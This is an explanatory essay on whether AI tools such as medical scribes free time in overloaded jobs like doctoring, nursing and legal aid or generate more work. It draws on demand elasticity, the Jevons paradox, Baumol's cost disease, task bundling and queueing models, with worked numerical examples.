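# Whether AI Relieves Overloaded Jobs or Brings Them More Work

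## What saved time can become in an overloaded job

Suppose a family doctor sees patients until five o'clock and writes up her notes at home in the evening. Her clinic then buys an AI scribe, software that listens to each consultation and drafts a note for her to read, correct and sign. If the notes now take half an hour less each day, how is that half hour used?

A doctor who saves half an hour a day with AI might stop work earlier. She might spend longer with the patients already booked, or call those whose test results are waiting on her desk. The clinic might book another patient into the day. Or its manager might notice that ten doctors saving half an hour each save five hours a day in total, and decide not to replace a colleague who retires. Many forecasts of job loss start from the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, but speeding up a task could lead to any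 of these outcomes.

What saved time becomes is least obvious in an *overloaded job*, one with more work than fits in the paid hours. Doctors, nurses, teachers, social workers and legal aid lawyers often hold such jobs. *Neglected work* is the useful work they skip, cut short or postpone for lack of time. It differs from a *backlog*, which consists of requests still waiting for service and can be counted. Neglected work often leaves no record, since a patient who never heard that diet counseling was available does not join a queue for it.

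Saved time raises a staff's *capacity*, the amount of service it can deliver in a period. The staff can use the extra capacity to see more people or to raise the *service standard*, meaning how much they do for each client and how carefully. Some of the additional people come only because of the saving. This extra demand, which uses up part or all of the time saved, is called *rebound*. Economists call it the Jevons paradox when it is so large that total use of the resource rises. *Displacement* is a fall in the number of people employed in an occupation because machines do its tasks.

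Automating one task well is not enough to displace a worker. The AI scribe drafts notes, but the doctor still has to examine, prescribe and explain. To automate the job, software would have to do all of this, or enough of it that nobody needed to employ a doctor for the rest. The job would then have no other duties to fill the freed hours. When software automates only one task, the worker can spend the saved time on other duties, and an overloaded job has plenty of them. The saving leads to fewer posts only if an employer decides to divide the work among fewer people.

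### An accounting of saved hours

Whatever the clinic does, the uses of the time have to add up to the time:

> hours saved = shorter working hours + more clients served + more time per client + other tasks, including checking the AI + staff hours cut

Take an invented clinic with ten doctors who together handle 1,000 visits a week, each lasting 20 minutes with the note included. The scribe takes half an hour a day off each doctor's writing, which makes 25 hours over a five-day week. The hours might divide like this:

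| Use of the time | Hours a week | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter working hours | 6 | 36 minutes a week less for each doctor |
| More clients served | 6 | 18 more visits |
| More time per client | 4 | about 14 seconds more per visit |
| Other tasks, including checking the AI | 7 | 5 hours correcting drafts, 2 answering messages |
| Staff hours cut | 2 | a part-time doctor's contract shrinks by two hours |
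| Total | 25 | |

Twenty-five hours is about 6% of ten 40-hour weeks, yet visits rise by less than 2% and no patient would notice the 14 seconds. A clinic run differently could use all 25 hours for 75 more visits, or cut more than half a full-time post.

A study that uses the record system's log to time doctors' note-writing can establish the 25 saved, but none of the five uses of that time. Evening log-ins would show some of the reduction in working hours. The appointment book would show the 18 extra visits, but not whether those patients came off a waiting list, which would reduce a backlog, or asked only because slots had opened up, which would be rebound. Measuring time per client requires timing the consultations. Staff cuts may come only with the next budget, after a short trial has ended. Checking needs care because the log may already count the minutes spent correcting drafts as note-writing.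 If so, those minutes have already been subtracted from the measured saving, and entering them on the right-hand side would count them twice.

### How much work goes undone

How the saved hours divide should depend a good deal on how much work is waiting to be done. In *Revisiting the Time Needed to Provide Adult Primary Care*, Porter, Boyd and colleagues (2022) estimated how long US primary care doctors would need to do all of their work. They built 1,000 hypothetical lists of 2,500 adult patients each, drawn from a national health survey so that every list resembled the adult population. For each patient, they worked out which preventive services and vaccinations the 2020 national recommendations called for and which of the ten most common chronic diseases the patient had. A doctor working alone would need 26.7 hours per working day: 14.1 for preventive care, 7.2 for chronic disease, 2.2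 for acute complaints, and 3.2 for documentation and the electronic inbox.

More than ten of those hours are counseling. Advice on weight loss alone takes 4.1 hours a day, because the trials in which such counseling worked used twelve or more sessions a year. This is also why the figure is so much higher than earlier ones, such as a 2003 estimate of 7.4 hours for all preventive care. *Family Physicians as Team Leaders*, which arrived at 21.7 hours a day under older guidelines, reported that family physicians actually spent about 1.3 hours of their day on prevention.

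Half an hour saved on notes is about 2% of the 26.7 hours, and even a scribe that eliminated all documentation and inbox work would leave 23.5. By these estimates, a doctor could spend all the time a scribe is likely to save on recommended care and still fall far short of the guidelines. But other staff could do much of the excess work. Porter and colleagues estimated that the doctor's own day would fall to 9.3 hours if dietitians, counselors, nurses and assistants took on everything they legally can, and if the team also took over half the doctor's chronic and acute care.

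The 26.7-hour estimate is less precise than it looks, because Porter and colleagues found little evidence on how long a visit for a chronic disease takes and assumed ten minutes per disease. Assuming five minutes lowers the total by 3.6 hours. A list of 1,500 patients would still need 16 hours a day. The total fell well inside a normal working day, to 4.5 hours, only when they combined a short list, a full team and every other favorable assumption. They regard 26.7 hours as a lower bound because they left out rarer diseases and allowed no breaks between patients.

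That holds only if the guidelines measure what patients need, and there are good reasons to doubt that they do. Expert panels write recommendations one condition at a time, so they can recommend a service that is worth having on its own but not worth the time it takes from everything else. A working group of the Guidelines International Network, an association of the bodies that write such recommendations, conceded in *Is ‘too much medicine’ a guideline‐driven phenomenon?* that guidelines contribute considerably to the overload. It wants guideline writers to consider the "time needed to treat", and it argues that a patient with several illnesses needs a doctor who helps to choose among the recommendations rather than one who works through them in order. Porter and colleagues also counted the time for every service a patient qualified for, though many patients would decline a year of diet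 sessions. According to *Assessment of Physician Priorities in Delivery of Preventive Care*, just 8% of US adults get every recommended preventive service, partly because doctors lack time and partly because patients do not follow the advice. A large part of the 26.7 hours is therefore work that no one would do even if doctors had the time, although it would be surprising if leaving it out brought the true figure down to eight hours.

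In hospital nursing, researchers can more directly ask staff what they skipped. In *Prevalence, patterns and predictors of nursing care left undone in European hospitals*, Ausserhofer, Zander and colleagues (2013) used a 2009–2010 survey of 33,659 nurses in 488 hospitals across twelve countries. From a list of 13 tasks, nurses marked an average of 3.6 that had been necessary on their most recent shift but that they had left undone for lack of time.

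Some 53% of nurses had not found time to comfort or talk with patients, 42% had not written or updated care plans, and 41% had not taught patients and families what they needed to know. Far fewer had left pain management (10%) or treatments and procedures (9%) undone. Ausserhofer and colleagues infer that nurses informally rank their tasks, putting immediate physical risk first and conversation last. If they are right, nurses would spend extra time first on work that hardly affects a count of patients treated. Some of that time could come from work that needs no nursing training, such as carrying food trays or answering telephones. A third of the nurses surveyed said they often did such work, and nurses left more care undone in hospitals where this was common.

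Nurses' reports can also exaggerate. The nurse judges what was necessary, a task marked as undone may have needed two minutes or forty, and the next shift may have done it. The result is a number of tasks, not hours, so it can't be entered directly in the accounting above. It also depends heavily on how the question is asked. A systematic review, *The association between nurse staffing and omissions in nursing care*, reports that 88% of nurses in the twelve countries left something undone on their last shift. It cites 55% for a study in Kuwait and 98% for a Swiss study that used a different list and asked about the previous seven days.

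Lack of time may not explain everything that nurses attribute to it. After adjusting for other differences between hospitals, Ausserhofer and colleagues found that each additional patient per nurse was associated with only about a tenth of a task more left undone, a weaker relation than we would expect if lack of time were the only cause. But their model probably understates the relation, because it also adjusts for a work environment score that includes nurses' opinions on whether staffing is adequate.

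The unmet need for legal aid can be estimated by surveying the public. In late 2021 the Legal Services Corporation, the largest funder of civil legal help for poor Americans, commissioned a survey of more than 5,000 adults. *The Justice Gap* (2022), its report on the results, found that 74% of low-income households had faced at least one civil legal problem in the past year, most often over consumer matters, health care, housing or income support. Low-income people got no legal help or not enough for 92% of the problems that affected them substantially.

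The formula behind that 92%, from the report's chapter *Seeking and Receiving Legal Help*, counts every problem for which the person sought no legal help as unmet. People sought help for 25% of their substantial problems and got less than they needed for about two-thirds of those. So roughly 75 of the 92 points come from problems for which people sought no legal help, and only about 17 from problems for which they sought help but didn't get enough. Some of the 75 points reflect people who would have sought help if it had cost less, since 46% of those who had left a problem without legal help gave cost as a reason. But Americans with incomes of at least four times the poverty level also went without enough help for 78% of their substantial problems, and most of them could presumably have paid for at least some advice.

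Many people do not think they need a lawyer, and they may be right. The American Bar Foundation's *State of the Art in Civil Legal Needs Surveys* (2025) distinguishes events that the law could resolve from legal needs, which are events that take legal expertise to resolve, and notes that the expertise can come from a friend or from the person concerned. In a survey it describes from England and Wales, people thought that 53% of their disputes called for legal expertise, and 31% of disputes were classed as unmet needs. Much of the gap between 31% and 92% surely comes from the definition, but the country and the population also differ, so the gap is not a clean measure of exaggeration. In *Access to What?*, Sandefur (2019) goes further and rejects the phrase "unmet legal need" for the whole problem, arguing that people lack just resolutions, which do not always require a lawyer's help.

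Counting only people who asked for help gives a closer measure of legal aid lawyers' workload. For four weeks in October 2021, every organization that the corporation funds logged its requests. They recorded about 147,000 eligible problems, equivalent to 1.9 million a year. In *Reports from the Field*, the corporation estimates that these organizations turn away 49% of the problems and cannot fully resolve about another 22%, which leaves 1.4 million a year without enough help. Only 18% of the refusals were cases the office would have taken if it had the funds. Another 52% fell outside the priorities that offices set to ration their resources, and the remaining 30% were mostly cases where the office lost touch with the person. More lawyer time would help with the first two groups, but the third needs someone to keep phoning people.

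Even 1.4 million real requests are not the kind of demand that creates jobs, because the clients cannot pay and somebody else has to. *LSC says $2 billion needed to address low-income Americans’ unmet civil legal needs* (2026) reports that the corporation asked Congress for $2.14 billion for fiscal 2027, the sum it says would let its grantees serve the eligible people they now turn away. Its funding for fiscal 2026 was $540 million, and the White House proposed $21 million for 2027, to cover the cost of closing it down.

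## When cheaper service raises or lowers the need for workers

Where customers, unlike legal aid clients, can pay for a service, saving labor can lower the price, and a lower price can attract enough new business to keep the staff busy or even require more of them. The English economist William Stanley Jevons described a similar effect with coal in *The Coal Question* (1865). Steam engines that got more work out of each ton had led Britain to burn more coal, because cheaper steam power was worth using in many more industries. Jevons feared that Britain would exhaust its mines, and argued that better engines would not prevent it.

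In the labor version of the Jevons paradox, the resource is an hour of human work. Steele and Cruz (2026) write in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* that the paradox holds only if customers buy much more when the price falls and the job needs human skills that technology cannot easily replace. Coal always met the second condition because even an efficient steam engine burns fuel, but software may eventually do a job without the worker.

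### How elastic demand has to be

The *price elasticity of demand* is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. Demand is elastic if that number is above 1 and inelastic if it is below 1.

Suppose an AI tool slightly reduces the human hours in each service. Assume for now that the tool is free, that wages stay the same and that competition forces employers to pass the whole saving on to customers. The price then falls by the percentage of hours saved times labor's share of the cost, because rent, equipment and supplies cost as much as before. Sales rise by that fall in price times the elasticity. Total hours are the number of services times the hours in each, so for small changes:

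> % change in total hours ≈ % of hours saved per service × (elasticity × labor's share of cost − 1)

Hours worked therefore rise only if elasticity × labor's share of cost is greater than 1. If hours per service fall by 10% and labor is 60% of the cost, the price falls by 6%, and the result depends on the elasticity:

| Elasticity | Services sold | Total hours worked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +3% | about −7% |
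| 1 | +6% | about −4% |
| 1.67 | +10% | about 0 |
| 2 | +12% | about +2% |

The rebound is the share of saved hours that new demand offsets, and it equals the elasticity of demand times labor's share. If labor's share is 60%, new demand offsets 30% of the saved hours at an elasticity of 0.5 and 120% at an elasticity of 2. In the second case total hours rise, which is the Jevons paradox.

Economists often put the threshold elasticity at 1. Bessen (2019) does so in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* because his model treats labor as the only cost, so a 10% saving in hours lowers the price by 10%. Imas uses the same rule in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, with the example of a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day. If each learns to make ten and customers want no more calculators than before, the firm fires nine workers. The rule is too optimistic for a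 service with large costs besides labor. If labor is 30% of the cost, the elasticity has to exceed 3.3.

### When somebody else pays

A patient who pays a flat $20 per visit still pays $20 after the clinic's costs fall by 6%. With no change in the price she sees, she has no new reason to come, and the elasticity does not matter. If nothing else changes, the clinic needs 10% fewer hours. (If patients were already waiting for appointments, the free hours can fill up anyway, but price has nothing to do with it.)

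The saving then goes to the clinic or to whoever pays it. An insurer might negotiate lower fees and eventually lower its premiums, but a slightly lower premium gives people little reason to see a doctor more often. A government with a fixed budget could buy more visits with the money. In the example above, the budget would pay for about 6% more visits, but total hours would still fall by about 4% because every extra visit also needs a room and supplies. A fixed budget has the same effect as an elasticity of 1, which is too low to keep hours from falling unless labor is the whole cost. Hours would rise only if the government increased the budget, perhaps because the service now seems better value.

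AI may not lower the price of a service. Axios' *How AI is making health care even less affordable* (2026) reports that the consultancy PwC forecasts a 9% rise in US medical costs for employers' plans in the following year. PwC names AI software and scribes as one of the largest drivers, because they document care more thoroughly, which supports higher bills. A clinic could spend fewer hours on each visit while insurers paid more for it.

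### Why demand runs out

The elasticity of demand for a service can change as its price changes. In Bessen's model, a customer has many possible uses for a product, some worth more to her than others, and buys enough for every use worth more than the price. A small price cut can add a lot to sales when the price is too high for most uses, but it can add little once she already buys enough for nearly all of them.

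Suppose a customer has ten uses for cloth, each taking one yard, and the values she places on them are spread evenly between $0 and $10. At $8 a yard, she buys two yards. A 10% price cut, to $7.20, raises that to 2.8 yards, or 40% more, so the elasticity of demand is 4. At $2 she buys eight yards, and a 10% cut adds only 0.2 of a yard, an elasticity of 0.25. If labor is the whole cost, cheaper production increases the total work until the price falls to $5, then reduces it. If labor is 60% of the cost, the turning point comes sooner, at $6.25.

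Bessen fitted a model of this kind to the history of three US industries:

| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

During the 19th century, labor productivity in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but Americans' consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the mills needed more workers. Later, productivity kept rising but demand did not keep up. Between 1958 and 2011, the number of production workers fell from over 300,000 to 16,000 in broadwoven cloth and from over 500,000 to 100,000 in steel.

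Bessen gives good reasons to think that falling prices did more than income growth to raise sales. From 1810 to 2011, real income per person rose thirtyfold, while output per hour in cotton textiles rose more than eight hundredfold. Consumption also began to grow quickly after particular inventions: the power loom in US mills (1814), the Bessemer steelmaking process (1856), and Ford's assembly line (1913).

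The pattern of rising and then falling employment is much better established than the elasticities or any other number in the table. Bessen calls the elasticities very rough. He estimated them by assuming a particular shape for the distribution of values and fitting it to the data. The fit is very close, but a flexible curve usually fits two series that both change smoothly over a century. Population growth accounts for part of the hundredfold rise in cloth. Imports account for some of the late job losses, since employment fell below the model's predictions after 1995 in textiles and after 1982 in steel.

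The amount of work left undone in overloaded jobs does not show that they are at the early, elastic stage, because a price cut brings in only customers who would pay the new price but not the old one. Some people with legal problems fit that description, given how many cited cost as their reason for not getting help. A price cut would not bring in a patient who would decline a year of free diet counseling, or a tenant who cannot afford a lawyer at any likely price.

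Bessen also limited the argument to ten or twenty years because he expected AI to automate some tasks in most occupations rather than whole occupations. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, he found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. But if software can do the entire job, people may buy far more of the service without employers hiring anyone to provide it.

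### What automation takes away and adds

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, describe production as a range of tasks, each done by people or by capital, which includes machines and software. Automation moves tasks from people to capital, which they call the displacement effect. It also has a productivity effect, because it makes production cheaper and the resulting growth in output raises demand for people in the remaining tasks. Technology can also have a reinstatement effect by creating tasks in which people have the advantage, such as database design after the arrival of computers.

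They keep track of all three with an identity:

> total pay = value added × labor's share of value added

In the simplest version of the model, labor's share of value added equals the proportion of tasks that people do. If AI reduces that share from 60% to 54%, value added must grow by about 11% to keep total pay the same.

Whether it grows that much depends on how much cheaper the AI is than the people it replaces. The earlier example assumed a free tool. If the tool instead costs half as much as the labor it replaces, the price falls by 3% rather than 6%, and the elasticity needed to preserve total hours doubles to 3.3. If it costs 90% as much, the price falls by only 0.6%, and the required elasticity is about 17. The tool takes over the same number of hours in every case, so one that saves little money can be worse for employment than one that saves a lot. Acemoglu and Restrepo think this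 danger is greatest where the replaced workers' wages were already low.

New tasks have mattered a great deal in the past. Acemoglu and Restrepo cite their earlier finding that about half of US employment growth from 1980 to 2015 was in occupations whose job titles or tasks had changed. But they also estimate that in the three decades before their paper, displacement by automation was stronger, and reinstatement through new tasks considerably weaker, than in the preceding decades. They infer both effects from changes in labor's share of each industry's value added that substitution between tasks cannot explain. Other causes of a falling labor share could therefore be mistaken for automation, although they found that their estimates agreed with separate measures of automation and new tasks.

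An AI that makes a service cheaper can also do some of the extra work that the lower price attracts. Carpena and Galle (2026), in *The Labor Market Impact of Occupation-Specific Technical Change*, compare how readily employers swap workers for machines with how readily customers buy more of the final product when its price falls. The difference between these two elasticities determines how cheaper machines affect workers. The more easily machines can replace workers, the more strongly demand must respond to lower prices to protect those workers.

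Demand may have to be well above the usual elasticity threshold of 1 to keep AI from raising unemployment much. In *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026), a simulation of firms that can hire AI workers as well as people, unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points when the elasticity was 1.5, by 0.7 points when it was 4, and by 0.3 points when it was 8. AI ended up doing about a third of the work regardless of the elasticity, but firms put the AI workers into new positions when demand was elastic and used them to replace people when it was less so. The figures depend on the simulated economy's rules and are no guide to actual unemployment.

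### The tasks left to people

If AI does most of a job, the remaining tasks may limit how much the worker can produce. Steele and Cruz give the example of an office that makes ten reports from ten units of software and ten of analysts' time. They assume that neither input can easily replace the other. Doubling the software's efficiency raises output to 13.3 reports. By the same formula, even unlimited software could not raise output above 20 without more analyst time. An extra hour of analysts' work would therefore be worth more than before.

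In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) develop this idea for a single worker. The title refers to the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory of production, in which one weak part ruins the whole. Kremer named it after the faulty rubber seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, a job's output is the quality of all its tasks multiplied together, and the quality of each human task depends on how much time the worker spends on it. When a machine takes over a task, the worker has more time for each remaining task and does it better.

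Suppose a job has five tasks, and a worker spends an hour on each and achieves a quality of 1. Output is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. An AI then takes over one task at the same quality. The worker now has 75 minutes for each of the other four, their quality rises to 1.25, and output rises to 1.25⁴, or 2.44. The AI could do its task at just 41% of the worker's former quality without lowering output. In general, if AI does *k* of *n* tasks, output rises when

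> (AI quality ÷ former human quality)^k × (n ÷ (n − k))^(n − k) > 1

The 2.44 is not believable as a forecast, because the formula implies that doubling the time spent on all five tasks would multiply output by 32. In a version where doubling the time only doubles output, the same automation gives a gain of about 20%. In both versions, partial automation can make a worker more valuable, which is why Gans and Goldfarb find that labor income can rise. The mechanism is plausible for an overloaded worker, since a doctor with fewer notes to write can listen more carefully. It is less plausible for tasks she already does well enough, where an extra 15 minutes would add almost nothing.

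That model assumes that the remaining tasks stay in one person's job. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) examines how costly it is to separate them. If separating a task costs little, the bundle is weak, so AI takes over the task and the human job shrinks. Employment then falls if demand is sufficiently inelastic. If separation is costly, the bundle is strong, and AI helps with part of the work while a person still provides the whole service.

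In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, Garicano describes what makes a bundle of tasks strong, or hard to split up. The worker may not know in advance which tasks a client will need, as when a routine customer service call reveals a complicated problem. Doing one task may improve another, as when a radiologist reads a scan better after talking to the patient. And when AI drafts a document that a person signs, someone must be responsible if it is wrong. A family doctor's job has all of these features, which suggests that a scribe will not soon split it into separate services.

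Travel agents' work was a weaker bundle of tasks. Online booking took over searching for flights and issuing tickets, and employment is now more than 60% below its peak around 2000. Average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% to 99% of the private-sector average. Garicano attributes the rise to agents moving into planning and luxury travel. Some of it may have come from the lowest-paid agents leaving, which would raise the average even if nobody's pay increased.

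Clients can buy freelance work one task at a time, so it is a natural place to look for weak bundles. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compares job postings on the freelance marketplace Upwork with what people do in ChatGPT. Content writing is much more common in ChatGPT than on Upwork, and between early 2023 and early 2025 postings for it fell at more than twice the rate of postings overall. Postings related to AI had budgets about 52% higher than others in the same kind of work. But in 20 of 63 categories, demand moved in the opposite direction from what one would expect if ChatGPT simply replaced freelancers. The researchers, who work for OpenAI and Upwork, present the comparison as descriptive rather than as proof that ChatGPT replaced the writers.

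Bottleneck tasks protect workers only while people do them better or more cheaply than AI. Imas points out that an employer gains more from automating the last human task in a job than from automating one of twenty, because only automating the last one eliminates the salary. This makes jobs with few tasks, such as long-haul truck driving, more vulnerable than their current use of AI suggests. It also means a worker could become steadily more valuable until shortly before her employer no longer needs her.

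Strong bundles of tasks can weaken too. In a July 2026 talk summarized in Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), Garicano argued that unbundling is the real threat to workers. If AI makes it easy to pass work back and forth, employers can split jobs that used to hold together. In Gans's *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (2026), a bundle can also protect a senior job while eliminating the junior role that used to include the automated task.

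Pay can fall even in a secure job. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, draws on work by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson, who ask whether automation removes the expert or the routine part of an occupation. Removing the routine part leaves a job that demands more skill, so wages can rise while employment falls. If automation removes the expert part instead, more people can do the job, and employment can rise while wages fall. However the job is structured, better work creates more jobs only if demand from customers or funders grows enough.

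### Baumol's cost disease

Productivity elsewhere in the economy matters as well as productivity within a service, because employers compete for the same workers. The economist William Baumol explained the consequences in the 1960s. His example was a string quartet, which takes as many musicians and minutes to perform as it ever did.

Suppose a factory worker and a nurse both earn $20 an hour. Output per hour in the factory doubles, and wages there rise to $40. The hospital has to pay about as much or lose its nurses. The factory's labor cost per item hasn't changed, but half an hour of nursing now costs about $20 instead of $10, even though the nurse's work is the same. This is an example of *Baumol's cost disease*, in which services whose productivity grows slowly become more expensive relative to everything else. If people keep buying these services anyway, a growing share of the workforce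 ends up providing them. Haver Analytics applies the argument to health care and notes that roughly one in ten jobs across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, is now in health or social care. Rising costs may also contribute to overload, since they give funders a reason to leave posts unfilled.

AI could slow the cost disease by raising productivity in services. Baumol did not think slow productivity growth was inevitable. In a 1967 passage quoted by Coey (2025), he called it "a matter of degree" and observed that mass media had created close substitutes for live performance. A one-time saving, however, only delays the rise in costs. The invented clinic's scribe saved about 6% of its doctors' hours. If real wages rise by 1.5% a year, the labor cost of a visit returns to its old level in a little over four years. To cure the disease, AI would have to keep reducing the hours per visit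 every year, which means moving on from notes to tasks that now seem to need a doctor.

If AI instead improves mainly at tasks that software already does, the disease could get worse. Those tasks would become very cheap, and most of the remaining cost would be paying people. Garicano expects something like this for the economy as a whole, where work that depends on authority and relationships would limit the gains from abundant machine reasoning.

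*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) reaches a different long-run result, in which capital does all the production. In its model, machines learn from accumulating data and keep taking over new tasks, which eventually outweighs the Baumol effect even when tasks cannot easily replace one another. The disagreement is about whether people will keep some tasks, either because machines cannot do them or because clients insist on a person.

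The cost of care and teaching will also depend on how AI affects other employers. If AI makes office workers more productive and raises their pay, hospitals and schools will have to match that pay. If it reduces office hiring, more people may train as nurses and teachers, and hospitals and schools could fill vacancies without raising wages as much.

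## Waiting lists and professional discretion

Many overloaded services charge their clients little or nothing, so something other than price has to limit demand to what the staff can handle. Usually delay does this, and economists call it *rationing by waiting*. It works because some people who would accept an appointment tomorrow will not wait three months for one.

Suppose 130 people a week seek care at a clinic that can serve 100. An AI tool raises the clinic's capacity by 10%, to 110. The clinic still needs all its staff, because 20 people a week go without care. It has surplus staff only if its capacity rises above 130. At a capacity of 140, it could serve all 130 people with about 7% fewer staff.

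Even below 130, the jobs are safe only if a funder pays the non-staff costs of the extra visits. Otherwise the clinic may keep serving 100 people and cut staff hours by about 9%, no matter how many others go without.

Some people leave the original clinic's waiting list because they recover, pay for private care, move away or die. If nobody did, the list would grow by 30 names a week indefinitely. The Nuffield Trust's *Why is the planned care waiting list coming down* examines a month in which English hospitals completed only 86 courses of planned care for every 100 new referrals, yet the list was starting to shrink. A shrinking list is therefore weak evidence that a service has caught up with demand.

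### Why small savings can matter near overload

Waits can be long even where capacity exceeds demand. Patients arrive at random, and a doctor can't use Tuesday's idle hour to treat Thursday's crowd. In the simplest model of a queue, with one doctor, random arrivals and service times that vary randomly:

> average days from arrival to finish = 1 ÷ (patients she can serve per day − patients arriving per day)

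If a clinician can treat 10 patients a day and 9.5 arrive, the average time from arrival to the end of treatment is 1 ÷ (10 − 9.5), or 2 days. Treatment takes a tenth of a day and the rest is waiting. If an AI tool lets her treat 10.5 a day, the average falls to 1 day, so a 5% gain in speed halves the delay. But if the shorter wait attracts more patients and arrivals rise to 10 a day, the average returns to 2 days, even though she treats more patients than before.

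The same tool does much less for a doctor with time to spare. With 8 arrivals a day, it would shorten the average time from 0.5 to 0.4 days. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) describes a similar pattern for several physicians working in parallel. The chance that a patient has to wait is modest until the physicians are busy about 80% of the time, then rises sharply.

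This arithmetic assumes that AI speeds up the work without making it less predictable. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, consider a tool that drafts quickly but makes some errors that reviewers miss. Most tasks then take a few minutes to check, and a few come back for hours of repair. A long repair holds up everyone behind it, so the average wait depends on how much service times vary. For one worker, a standard formula gives:

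> average wait before service = arrival rate × average of (service time)² ÷ [2 × (1 − arrival rate × average service time)]

Squaring gives the long cases extra weight. Suppose a task always takes 20 minutes by hand. With AI it takes 8 minutes to check, but one task in 20 needs another three hours of repair. The average falls to 17 minutes, and the wait could go either way:

| Tasks arriving per hour | Average wait by hand | Average wait with AI |
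|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 40 minutes | about 1.9 hours |
| 2.94 | about 8.2 hours | about 4.5 hours |

At the lower load, AI saves three minutes a task but nearly triples the wait. Near overload, saving those three minutes shortens the wait by more than the added unpredictability lengthens it. At 3.2 tasks an hour, handling everything manually would take 64 minutes of work every hour, and the queue would grow without limit. To prevent that, the worker would have to send more than about 42% of tasks through the AI. This helps only because checking and repairing the AI's work takes less human time than doing the task by hand, which a fast draft doesn't guarantee.

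### Whether shorter waits attract more patients

Economists also use an elasticity to measure how demand responds to waiting, the percentage change in demand when the wait gets one percent longer. Martin and Smith (1999), in *Rationing by waiting lists*, estimated it from more than 4,000 observations of planned surgery in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) and found it was low. Their later study, *Using panel methods to model waiting times for National Health Service surgery* (2003), found that it varied by specialty but was always quite small. Martin and Smith expected extra resources to shorten waits without stimulating much new demand.

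Later work mostly agrees. *The Effect of Hospital Spending on Waiting Times* (Brindley, Lomas and Siciliani, 2023) puts English estimates of the elasticity of demand with respect to waiting time at around −0.1 or −0.2, so a 10% shorter wait would raise demand by 1% or 2%. *The Effect of Waiting Times on Demand and Supply for Elective Surgery* (Riganti, Siciliani and Fiorio, 2017) found elasticities of −0.15 to −0.24 for nine procedures across Italy's regions. It also cites an Australian estimate of −1.7 for public hospitals, and suggests that Australia's large private sector makes it easier for patients to switch between public and private care.

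These figures might seem to imply that little of the extra capacity would be filled. Near overload, that is wrong. Take the doctor whose capacity rises from 10 to 10.5 patients a day, and let arrivals respond to the total time from arrival to finish:

| Elasticity | Arrivals per day | Days from arrival to finish | Share of extra capacity filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 | 1.00 | 0% |
| −0.1 | 9.8 | 1.45 | 62% |
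| −0.2 | 9.9 | 1.64 | 78% |
| −1.7 | almost 10 | 1.94 | 97% |

With the English elasticities, the rebound is partial. Patients wait less than before, but new arrivals take up most of the time saved. A small percentage rise in arrivals is enough to do this, because the tool added only 5% to capacity. With the Australian figure, the rebound is almost full. The calculation is only an illustration, since the estimates come from surgical lists with waits of weeks or months.

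The way most of these studies measure demand is also a problem. Riganti and colleagues, like Martin and Smith before them, assume that demand and supply are in balance, so they use the number of operations performed as the number demanded. When a waiting list is growing, however, people want more operations than hospitals can perform, so this measure understates demand.

*Should I stay or should I go?* (Sivey, 2016) isolates the effect of waiting more convincingly, using records of 2.7 million visits to 38 emergency departments in the Australian state of Victoria. When a patient arrives in immediate danger of death, staff are drawn away from everyone else, so minor cases wait longer for reasons unrelated to how many of them came. Sivey estimated an elasticity of about −0.25 for low-urgency patients, and the number who walked out rose by nearly as much as the number treated fell. The response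 was weaker at night and on weekends, when few family doctors were open. The method measures only the response of people who had already come to the hospital. A lasting cut in waits might also bring in people who now stay at home, so the long-run response could be larger.

Hospitals respond to waiting times as well. A long list can push doctors to work harder, out of concern for patients or because managers have targets to meet, and a shorter list relieves the pressure. In the model that Brindley and colleagues use, both responses weaken the effect of new capacity:

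> % fall in waiting time ≈ % rise in capacity ÷ (demand elasticity + supply elasticity, ignoring signs)

With a demand elasticity of 0.2 and a supply elasticity of 0.1, which is typical of recent English studies, 1% more capacity shortens waits by about 3.3%. Earlier studies put the supply elasticity at 3 to 5, and at 3 the same increase shortens waits by only 0.3%. The one direct estimate that Brindley and colleagues cite is closer to the lower figure. In the US health system for veterans, 10% more capacity cut primary care waits by 2.1%. Either veterans switch into the system readily when waits fall, or much of the new capacity went into something besides seeing more patients.

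### When the worker decides what counts as finished

A doctor has to judge when she has asked enough questions, whereas a factory can specify when a part is complete. *Operations Systems with Discretionary Task Completion* (Hopp, Iravani and Yuen, 2007) models one or two workers who can, at each moment, continue with the current client, which improves the result, or stop and take the next one. When the queue is long, continuing keeps more clients waiting, so they stop sooner. This avoids some of the delay but lowers the quality of the result.

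When extra capacity leaves fewer people waiting, a clinician may reasonably spend a few more minutes with the current patient, because doing so delays fewer others. Hopp, Iravani and Yuen showed that adding capacity can even make congestion worse.

The doctor in the earlier example can serve 10 patients in an eight-hour day, at 48 minutes each, and the AI tool reduces that to about 46 minutes. If she spends just those two saved minutes with the patient, the average time from arrival to finish returns to 2 days, even if patients arrive no more often than before. If she extends appointments to 49 minutes to allow a proper conversation about diet, the average rises to about 3.4 days. A manager who looked only at the queue would conclude that the tool had failed, although patients might prefer the longer appointment.

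Anand, Paç and Veeraraghavan (2011), in *Quality–Speed Conundrum*, study a related choice, in which the provider sets a general pace and price and customers decide whether to join the queue. Customers value time with the provider but dislike waiting. As more providers compete, the price rises and each provider works more slowly, the opposite of what we would expect from ordinary models of competition. When the same customers are spread over more offices, each office has a shorter line, so it can offer longer appointments, and customers will pay more for them. If AI has a similar effect to adding providers, a private practice might sell better appointments instead of cheaper ones.

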